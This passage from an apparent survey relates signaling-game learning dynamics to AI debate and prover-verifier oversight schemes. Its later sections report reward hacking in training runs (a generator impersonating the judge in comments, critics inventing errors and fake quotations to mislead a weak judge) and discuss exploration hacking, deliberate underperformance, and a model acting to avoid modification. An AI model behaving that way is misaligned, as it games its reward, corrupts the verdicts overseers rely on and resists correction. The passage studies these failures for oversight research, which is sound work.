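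In the game with two separating equilibria, the sender gets 4 under the honest code and 2 under the reversed one. Both equilibria are strict, so learners can settle on either. If receivers treat the two signals alike, senders prefer the reversed code only when more than 80% of receivers read the signals in reverse, so learners probably reach the honest code more often.

### Why hybrid equilibria are hard to reach

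The hybrid game is a model of reputation. A firm is "sane" with probability 0.6 and otherwise "crazy". A sane firm can accommodate a rival or start a price war, and a crazy firm always starts a price war. The rival then stays in the market or leaves. In equilibrium, sane firms start a price war 2/3 of the time, and rivals who face a price war stay 2/3 of the time.

Projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent and PPO never settled at this equilibrium, even when they started near it. A sane firm's price war works like a false signal of need in the Sidney game, where the replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium. Mirror ascent with infinitely small steps would therefore circle the equilibrium here too. But each finite step moves in a straight line while the circle curves, so it lands slightly further out and the path spirals outward.

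Optimistic mirror ascent adjusts each step for the expected change in the gradient, and it reached the equilibrium in every run of the two-type game. In the four-type game, all 50 runs that started near the equilibrium also reached it, but they took between 6,033 and 10,630 steps, compared with a median of about 40 with two types. Of the runs that started at random points, 18% were still far from the equilibrium after 12,000 steps.

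### Sets of equilibria without a strict point

Sahitaj and colleagues say that learners reliably reach strict equilibria and fail to reach others. This fits most of the isolated equilibria they tested, but their game with several pooling equilibria suggests an exception.

In that game, type 1 has probability 0.6, and the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver takes act 1. The receiver wants the act to fit the type. If type 1 is still at least as likely as type 2 after either signal, receivers learn to take act 1 every time. Senders then earn 1 with either signal, so they have no incentive to change. About a third of all possible sender strategies meet this condition, and each of them is part of an equilibrium. Sahitaj and colleagues counted a run as successful only if every sender ended up using the same signal.

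They suggest that the failed runs got trapped near points that were not equilibria or drifted toward the wrong corner. Judging by the payoffs, though, many of these runs seem to have stopped at other equilibria. About half of the runs that started near a pooling equilibrium failed under each of the three methods with exact payoffs, yet the average final distance over all those runs was about 0.02, just outside the tolerance of 0.01. PPO may have succeeded more often because random sampling kept it moving at points where it would have stopped with exact payoffs.

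The partial pooling square in a Lewis game with three states works the same way. Near its center, mirror ascent lowers the probability of every choice outside the square and does not favor any choice within it, so learners that start nearby stop there.

This is consistent with the theorem. No point on the square is strict, so none is variationally stable. Learners who start slightly away from a point will stop near it rather than at it, but they still end up at partial pooling.

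The experiments don't show how often gradient methods end on the square, because none of the games was a Lewis game with three or more states. PPO might escape the square more often than mirror ascent, because the version that Sahitaj and colleagues used gives a small bonus for unpredictable choices. This bonus pushes probabilities toward equality, much like the mutation that destabilizes partial pooling in populations.

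### Q-learners with shared interests

Q-learning is a simpler form of reinforcement learning that doesn't calculate gradients. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option in each situation and usually picks the option with the highest estimate. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a Q-learning sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, where messages don't directly affect payoffs and the receiver tries to choose an act close to the state. In this study, the receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally.

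When the two players want the same act, babbling is unstable. Suppose the sender uses one message slightly more often in state $x$. The receiver then answers that message with an act slightly closer to $x$, which makes the message more rewarding in that state, so the sender uses it there even more.

The sender doesn't necessarily learn to reveal everything, though. Calvano and colleagues prove that a language can last only if it gives the middle state its own message, groups only neighboring states together, and has adjacent groups that differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the worst such language has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side of the middle state. Its payoff gain over babbling is still 98% of the gain from perfect communication.

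That figure depends on how the game rewards near misses. The worst language has only nine distinct meanings for 21 states, but grouping neighboring states lowers the payoff only slightly because the receiver's act is still nearly right. In a Lewis game, where a near miss earns nothing, a language with nine meanings for 21 equally likely states would earn 9/21, or 43%.

In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the sender ended with between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain. Another 1,000 started from full revelation, but none kept it, and the sender ended with between 98.5% and 99.7%. Full revelation breaks down because the sender experiments. Since any message might be an experiment, receivers choose acts closer to the middle. The sender then gains by exaggerating in extreme states, and the states at each end merge into groups. When the sender reduced its experimentation very slowly,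 it nearly always found the fully revealing language.

Exploration can also affect selection through risk dominance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that independent learners who explore reach the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. Its example is a game in which both players earn $K$ if both choose action 1, earn 0 if both choose action 0, and lose $P$ if they differ. The better equilibrium in this game is also risk-dominant, because a player who deviates alone loses $K+P$ there and only $P$ at the worse one. The example therefore doesn't separate risk dominance from higher payoff. In a two-player game, the two criteria can conflict only if the players' payoffs differ, as in inform-or-babble, or a player has more than two actions.

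### Q-learners with a biased sender

Two studies reach different answers for games in which the sender wants a higher act than the receiver does. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let both players learn. They used six states and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Every run settled, most at or very close to an equilibrium.

Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. They reached the second when the sender was almost indifferent between the two. Below 0.1, a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but the learners reached it only when the bias was almost zero. More exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium. Each new payoff makes up 10% of a learner's estimate, so older payoffs count for less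 over time. Simulated learners in Lewis games likewise get stuck less often when older successes count for less.

Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, prove that with a biased sender and a receiver who responds at once, none of the game's equilibria is stable. With six states, their theorem covers every bias above 0.1, including biases at which Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled. When Calvano and colleagues simulated the game with 21 states, the sender used one or more shared messages for the highest states. In lower states it kept exaggerating by sending messages it had used for higher states, and the receiver kept adjusting. The messages were still highly informative at any moment, and both players earned more on average than at the best equilibrium.

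The treatment of unused messages probably explains much of the difference. Calvano and colleagues' sender never stops experimenting, so the receiver keeps learning how to respond to every message. A message sent only by accident carries no information about the state, so the receiver responds with an action near the middle of the range. Senders in states near the middle then start using that message, which disturbs the rest of the language. Condorelli and Furlan's learners gradually stop experimenting, so their responses to unused messages stop changing and the equilibrium can last.

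The receiver's learning speed may also matter. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication could become less informative, or even collapse, if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender. Condorelli and Furlan found no collapse, but they only simulated senders and receivers that learned at the same rate.

Catteeuw and Manderick, in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, found that learning sometimes produced honest signaling alongside dishonest signaling in games where honesty was not evolutionarily stable. They also found games where honesty was stable but did not emerge.

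### Neural networks

All the learners so far store a separate number for each option in each situation. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns in one situation changes its behavior in others. The theorems above therefore don't apply directly.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), selfish agents with conflicting interests failed to negotiate when they could exchange only free, initially meaningless symbols, while agents that also valued their partner's reward used the symbols effectively. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that standard algorithms could learn to communicate when interests partly conflicted, and communicated more when the game was more cooperative. This matches the pattern among Q-learners. But Condorelli and Furlan point out that nobody has worked out the equilibria of the game used in the 2021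 paper, a version of Crawford and Sobel's game on a circle. Its results therefore can't show whether the networks reached the most informative equilibrium available.

Shared interests do not guarantee a good language either. Rita, Tallec and colleagues note in *Emergent Communication* that networks trained by reinforcement learning in Lewis games tend to develop languages with undesirable properties, which they study in terms of overfitting and generalization. Sender and receiver can also learn to coordinate and earn a high payoff without interpreting the signals in the same way. This can happen in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), where they are in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward.

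Most of this research used networks that started with no language. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that more recent studies have begun to use language models. These models already associate words with meanings before the first round, so they start far from the random strategies in these simulations.

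## How far debate and prover training resemble signaling games

People cannot check everything that a strong AI model produces, so researchers have looked for ways to let a weak judge supervise it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, and the prover-verifier game both reward the arguing models for winning the verdict of a judge, which can be a person or a weaker model. The parts correspond to those of a signaling game:

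| Signaling game | Prover-verifier game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Prover | Two debaters with opposite interests |
| State | Whether the claim is true | Whether the claim is true |
| Signal | The argument | Both debaters' arguments |
| Receiver | Verifier | Judge |
| Act | Accept or reject | Verdict for one side |

The prover and the verifier both want the verifier to accept a true claim, but they disagree when the claim is false. This is closer to the Sir Philip Sidney game than to a Lewis game, because the parent and child in the Sir Philip Sidney game disagree only when the child is healthy.

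Arguments also differ from lanterns in that some can be made only for true claims. Anyone can claim that a number is not prime, but they can produce two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it only if the claim is true. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several economic models that might apply to debate, including cheap talk, disclosure (senders can hide evidence but not fake it) and persuasion (the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal). Which model fits depends on how much the judge can check. If the judge can't check anything, the game is cheap talk, however detailed the arguments are.

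### Who moves first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the order of moves determines which equilibria exist. Their verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth is. They want a protocol that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. They assume that such a protocol exists.

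A "move" here is the choice of a whole policy, such as a network's weights. If one player moves first, the relevant concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the best policy given that the follower will respond as well as possible. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which fall into four groups:

| Order of moves | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
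|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, with the problem revealed later (2 orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then the problem | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem | No | No | The prover hides everything |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing a policy (4 orders) | No | No | The verifier picks a fixed answer and checks nothing |

A small game shows why a prover who moves first is a problem. A bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prover can send a proof only if the bit is 1, can confess only if it is 0, and can always stay silent. Its payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to 1. If the prover commits to revealing the bit, the verifier gives 1 a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover commits to silence, the verifier gives 1 a probability of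 50%, and the loss is finite. The prover therefore stays silent, and the verifier learns nothing.

The logarithm matters in this example. If the payoff were the probability itself, the prover would average 1/2 whether or not it revealed the bit. The result also changes if the verifier has to accept or reject each claim. If 30% of claims are true and the verifier accepts any claim that is at least 50% likely, a prover that moves first would argue equally well for all the true claims and 3/7 of the false ones, and the verifier would accept 60% of claims. The arguments would carry information, but the verifier would be right 70% of the time, the same as if it rejected everything.

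If both players learn at once, the bit game ends well. Let $a$ be the share of 1s for which the prover sends the proof, and $b$ the share of 0s for which it confesses. A verifier that has learned these habits gives a silent prover's bit a probability of

$$\frac{1-a}{2-a-b}$$

of being 1. At $a=b=1/2$ this is 50%. A prover that takes this number as given does better to send the proof when the bit is 1 and to stay silent when it is 0, so $a$ rises and $b$ falls. At $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, silence means 1 only 10% of the time, which makes the proof even more valuable. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to full use of the proof from any start at which the prover sends every available message with some probability. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

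A prover that moves first takes into account that every proof it sends makes silence look worse. Anil and colleagues showed that gradient descent then drives both $a$ and $b$ to zero. So the same game and starting point lead to opposite results, depending on whether the prover's updates allow for the verifier's reaction. Ordinary training updates don't allow for it, but a model that could predict how its arguments would change the verifier's training would have a reason to act as if it moved first.

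When both players move simultaneously, the verifier can also end up ignoring the prover, while the prover has no reason to send informative messages. To guard against this, Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to solve the task in some experiments, so that its early messages would be related to the answer. In others, they updated the verifier several times for each update of the prover.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, proved a similar theorem for a game in which the verifier scores solutions to problems. The prover plays one of two roles. A "helpful" prover should give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" one should give wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The prover's reward has to meet two conditions:

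- A solution that fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) always earns more than one that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, those with higher scores earn more.

If the verifier moves first, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the verifier gave a positive score to a wrong solution, a sneaky prover would find and use that solution, and the verifier would incur a loss. The verifier can avoid any loss by scoring every solution correctly, so it does this in equilibrium.

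The same reasoning works if the players move simultaneously, because a helpful prover does better by being correct whatever the verifier does. This removes the coordination problem and makes the game easy, like those of Sahitaj and colleagues in which each type has one signal that is always best.

The theorem is limited because it lets the prover use any function from problems to solutions and assumes that a perfectly accurate verifier is available, which is in doubt when the verifier is weak. The reward in the main training runs also breaks the first condition. A solution with a below-average score earns −1 whether it is right or wrong, so a convincing solution that doesn't fit the role can earn more than an unconvincing one that does. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that neural networks will find the equilibrium efficiently.

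### What theorists of debate assume about training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, spelled out what training would have to achieve. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, in this case an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Buhl and colleagues break this down into three claims:

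1. Models of a realistic size can play such an equilibrium.
2. Training has settled at a local equilibrium, where further training brings little improvement.
3. This local equilibrium is also an approximate global equilibrium.

The third claim has the least support. Efficient algorithms exist for games that fit in a payoff table, which debate does not. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. They call this judgment "mostly a hunch", and they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't simply get stuck.

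Ruling out exploration hacking requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards. One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing well already. How to obtain robust guarantees is still an open problem.

A test that retrains one player at a time would miss a coordination failure. At partial pooling in a Lewis game, for example, the players can improve only if both change. This is less of a concern for two debaters with a fixed judge, because their game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, a given player gets the same payoff in every global equilibrium. But if the judge is learning too, all three could settle on a poor equilibrium that passes the test.

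*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard subclaims so that nobody can find the false one. For example, it can argue that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. A quick test may show that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

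In their protocol, a prover argues with an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can judge directly.

The prover earns rewards for correctly pointing out errors and inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each one a 90% probability of being true. The prover then has no large error to point out.

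Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium in which it moves first. The theorem has two main conditions. Some available prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $e$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho e$. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with $\rho=4$. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which has since been corrected.

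This differs from the result of Anil and colleagues, whose prover hides everything when it moves first, because the follower here is an opponent rather than the judge. The human's verdict in the last round doesn't depend on what the estimator has learned, and an honest prover can earn a positive reward against any estimator, so it has no reason to keep the estimator ignorant.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. They recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the estimator stays close to its best response to the prover. Their proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one, because it constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers and so can't be run in practice. The limit on the estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$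 is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

They also suggest that developers could use the prover's payoff to tell whether training had succeeded. That works only if the estimator is good, because a dishonest prover could earn just as much against a weak estimator.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on an AI safety forum, considers whether training might favor honesty because honest rebuttals are easier to find. In its version of debate, players take turns to rebut the last statement or concede. A convincing rebuttal earns 1 point, and a player whose statement is convincingly rebutted loses 2. If a rebuttal convinces the judge with probability $s$, and the opponent then refutes it with probability $t$, it is worth

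$$s-2t.$$

Suppose honest rebuttals of lies succeed 80% of the time and dishonest rebuttals of true statements succeed 30% of the time. Exposing a lie is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and attacking the truth is worth 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3, so both incentives favor honesty. The essay concludes that, roughly, lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

A commenter objected that if convincing dishonest rebuttals always exist, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The essayist conceded this but still thought dishonest rebuttals might be harder to find during training. The two agreed that sufficiently smart players would find them anyway, so honesty would lose its advantage.

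The argument about training is a claim about basins of attraction, since it says that honesty has an early advantage while debaters are still weak. That advantage can be decisive if it leads to an equilibrium that lasts. But the payoffs change as debaters improve. If dishonest rebuttals came to succeed half the time, exposing a lie would be worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 points, and debaters would do better to let lies pass. So the argument gives some reason to expect honesty from models of limited ability, but much less reason to expect it to survive further training.

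### What the signaling results predict

The five predictions below are inferences by analogy. They are based on results that have been proved or simulated for signaling games, but nobody has proved that these results carry over to debate or prover training.

**Strict honest equilibria should last once training reaches them.** Gradient methods return to a strict equilibrium after a small disturbance, and the region in which this is guaranteed shrinks with the smallest loss from deviating. In prover-estimator debate that loss can be tiny. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only $1/4^6$, or about 0.0002, while the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1. Against a good estimator, a prover that lies about 10% of questions loses a tenth of that guaranteed reward. Random variation in the rewards could easily hide this difference.

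Honest play can also weaken players' ability to expose lies. In the forum essay's game, honest players concede as soon as they can, so they get little practice. If they lose this ability, lying becomes advantageous again.

**A judge may learn to tell true claims from false ones on some topics but not others.** For example, it might follow arguments about arithmetic but accept every claim about statistics, because most of them are true. If claims are split evenly between the two topics and 70% of the statistical ones are true, a judge that gets all the arithmetic right is correct 85% of the time, and this average hides its failure to check statistics. Provers then have no reason to write checkable statistical arguments, and the judge has no reason to start checking arguments that were not written to be checked.

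The analogy with partial pooling in Lewis games is loose. Partial pooling is rarer when there are spare signals, and language has plenty of them. A judge's limited ability therefore seems a more likely cause of lumping different cases together than a failure to coordinate.

**When true claims are much more common than false ones, or the reverse, a judge can do well by ignoring the arguments.** The same happens in a Lewis game whose states are not equally likely. If 90% of claims are true, a judge who accepts every claim does better than one who follows arguments that point to the truth 80% of the time. Developers can avoid this during training by balancing true and false claims. Anil and colleagues used balanced labels, and Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Giving more weight to mistakes about the rarer kind of claim should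 have the same effect.

**A good default verdict can make ignoring the arguments risk-dominant.** This follows from the inform-or-babble game, where a high safe payoff favored babbling. Suppose a prover's effort to be informative pays off only if the judge listens with probability above $x$, and listening pays off for the judge only if the prover is informative with probability above $y$. If both sides' gains change in proportion to these probabilities, the informative equilibrium is risk-dominant only when

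$$x+y<1.$$

A judge that can abstain or call in a human has less to gain from listening, so $y$ is higher. If $x$ is 0.4, ignoring the arguments becomes risk-dominant once $y$ is above 0.6. Risk dominance is a better guide to the size of the basins of attraction than to where training ends, because a run that starts with informative arguments and an attentive judge may never come near the equilibrium where the judge ignores the arguments.

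**Conflict should produce partial honesty.** Suppose again that 30% of claims are true and that the verifier accepts only claims that are at least 50% likely to be true. Suppose also that the prover gains 1 from acceptance but loses 0.2 by making a convincing argument for a false claim, because such an argument is harder to construct. If it loses less than that by arguing convincingly for a true claim, the game has a hybrid equilibrium in which the prover argues convincingly for every true claim and 3/7 of the false ones, and the verifier accepts 20% of convincing arguments. As in the Sidney game, the less the sender loses by lying, the less often the receiver responds.

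Most of the gradient methods that Sahitaj and colleagues tested never settled at a hybrid equilibrium. Honesty and trust might therefore rise and fall during training, so measuring them only once could be misleading. Anil and colleagues mention that their verifier's performance on an image task fluctuated throughout training, although this can have many causes.

### Where the analogy breaks down

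Many training setups freeze the judge, so the prover faces an ordinary optimization problem and the two have nothing to coordinate. If a frozen judge accepts sound arguments 90% of the time and a certain fallacy 95% of the time, the prover learns to use the fallacy for both true and false claims. The verdict then carries no information about which claims are true, even though the judge never learned to ignore the prover's arguments. Freezing the judge gives it the first move, as in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem applies to a judge that has chosen the best possible policy, which a judge frozen for convenience has not done.

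A judge that learns from true labels has information from outside the conversation. It can train on arguments from many sources and learn what a good argument looks like before the current prover has settled on a way of arguing. This makes the judge less likely to ignore the arguments altogether. But labels are available only for questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions that people can't answer alone. The judge has to rely on what it learned from other questions when it judges those.

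If helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, a judge trained on labels can also reach high accuracy by recognizing style instead of correctness. This would count as complete success in a Lewis game, where any code that identifies the state is as good as any other, but in oversight it fails as soon as a dishonest prover copies the honest style. Anil and colleagues therefore test a verifier by freezing it and training the prover further against it. A good protocol has to withstand new senders, which most signaling models don't require.

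The sender's goals can change as well. UK AISI points out that reinforcement learning can modify them in response to the AI model's earlier actions, and that a model aware of this might act to avoid being modified. Such a model would choose signals partly for their effect on its own training, and none of the learning rules in the earlier proofs and simulations allows for this.

Pretrained models already share a language with their judge, so we can learn little about them from basin sizes measured from random starts. They probably start much closer to an informative equilibrium. But the prover and judge can also share mistakes. If both learned from text in which confident writing usually accompanied correct answers, the judge will start by trusting confidence, and the prover will easily learn to exploit that.

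Finally, developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. If the judge's behavior is fixed, the best policy gives each argument a probability proportional to

$$q_0(s)\,e^{u(s)/\beta},$$

where $q_0(s)$ is the starting model's probability of producing argument $s$ and $u(s)$ is its reward. Two arguments with equal rewards keep their original ratio. An argument that was initially 100 times rarer than another needs a reward advantage of about $4.6\beta$ to become equally common.

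Uniform mutation pushes strategies that earn the same payoff toward equal shares, whereas the penalty pulls the model back toward its original behavior. This pull helps preserve communication if that behavior was informative, but it helps keep checkable arguments rare if the starting model rarely produced them. The proofs that mutation destabilizes partial pooling therefore don't show that the penalty would too.

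## Training runs with language models

In most AI debate experiments, developers freeze the judge and train only the debaters. In prover-verifier experiments, they more often train both sides, which makes the setup closer to a signaling game.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to debate made judges more accurate, after earlier training experiments had not shown a significant gain. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that those debaters were assigned the answers they defended, which were wrong half the time. Such runs can show whether debate helps a judge, but not whether it leads models to give true answers, because the debaters don't choose which answer to defend.

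### Debate before a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. A model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles. As the generator, it solved a competition-style math problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged whether the final answer was correct. They sampled eight verdicts each time. If six favored the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

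The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The generator started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Two comparisons used the same starting model. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, the generator earned reward for matching the true answer, which the judge-based runs never used for training.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
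|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

At its peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only runs and the run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays near its best.

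To track how much the verdicts still revealed about the solutions, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$(a-w)\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{t(1-t)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $w$ is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, $t$ is the share of all solutions that it accepts, and $q$ is the share of all solutions that are correct. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.81. If the generator then learns tricks that get 69 correct and 24 wrong solutions accepted, its average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.93 while the coefficient falls to 0.33.

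This is roughly what happened without a critic. The generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although the judge had not changed. In runs with less training data, Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did.

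With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Slower training may explain part of this delay in exploitation, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. It is less clear why slower training would raise the peak.

The evidence on whether the critic has to learn is mixed. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the judge alone. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that selected the best of many sampled arguments instead of training the models. In that experiment, adding critiques raised accuracy, and optimizing the critic raised it little further.

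The generator and the critic both seem to have stopped improving well before training ended. Kenton and colleagues matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that the generator improved until about 40% of the way through and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear cycles. This test covers only strategies that appeared during the run, so a better one might exist that neither player tried.

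The critic did not end up honest. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training. By the end it rarely confirmed any, because its reward went up whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong. Some of its late critiques identified steps the generator had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem.

### When the critic exploits the judge

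These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limits also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players.

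A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also trained a generator and a critic on math problems with a frozen, weaker judge, but its result was less reassuring. The generator became more accurate, while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because the generator learns from the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong solutions rather than from how often the judge is right. Suppose each accepted solution receives a reward of 1, and an aggressive critic gets the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive 0.15 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favors them. Without a critic, the danger is that wrong solutions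 come to receive as much reward as correct ones.

The concurrent experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Their own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticizing solutions. The critic spoke last in both experiments, so speaking last can't by itself explain why only one critic took over. The token limit is a plausible cause, but nobody has changed it while keeping the models and problems of the other experiment the same.

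A weaker judge was easier to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the standard judge. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the arguments more honest.

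Kenton and colleagues trained two critics with the true answers while keeping the generator frozen. They rewarded one for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. This second critic had the same goal as the judge, as in a Lewis game, but the judge was frozen and couldn't learn what a new signal meant, so the critic had to find arguments that the judge already responded to.

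### Starting from a misaligned prompt

To test whether the outcome of training depends on the starting behavior, some runs began with a prompt that told the generator to give a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, but with the standard judge it recovered to a peak similar to that of ordinary runs, both with and without a critic. The generator learned to ignore the prompt, and its solutions became indistinguishable from those in the ordinary runs.

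With the weakened judge and no critic, the generator spent about 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt, then began to exploit the judge. In another run with this judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The generator still reached about the same peak accuracy, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge did worse than in debates with ordinary prompts. Training therefore removed the bad starting behavior only where it reduced the reward, and the critic was rewarded for misleading the weak judge.

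Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way for the generator to win. The prompt had not removed the model's ability to solve problems, and the model's output sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. If a model never tried the honest strategy, training could not reinforce it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to build such a case for debate by creating models that persistently and deliberately underperform on certain topics but not others.

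### Prover-estimator debate that barely trained

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. They conclude that the players either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into "non-informative equilibria", but their measurements look more like a failure to learn.

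The prover and estimator began as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated questions about long passages. A stronger model checked the subclaims. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned from these checks in every iteration, while the prover learned only in every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the prover and its starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover hardly changed. Its average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear learning, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations.

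A prover that stays near its starting point hasn't converged to a bad equilibrium, and its low reward is no evidence that it was playing a best response. The runs also fell well short of the assumptions in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and in a sample debate the 3-billion-parameter estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

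Guan and Hou call the failures structural and not merely a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. The small models, few updates and noisy rewards could explain the result even if the protocol's incentives have no flaw. The runs do show that incentives that are good in theory are not enough to start learning.

### Two rewards with the same starting payoff

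*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a simpler receiver, a fixed program that can check one kind of claim but not the other. Suppose a model has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If it says the code is buggy, it can give an input on which the code fails, which a test can confirm. No test can confirm that code is correct. The reward is $r$ for a confirmed bug and $b$ for saying "correct". On buggy code, a model that bluffs by saying "correct" always gets $b$, while a model that honestly tries to show the bug gets $r$ only if it finds a failing input, which happens with probability $p$.

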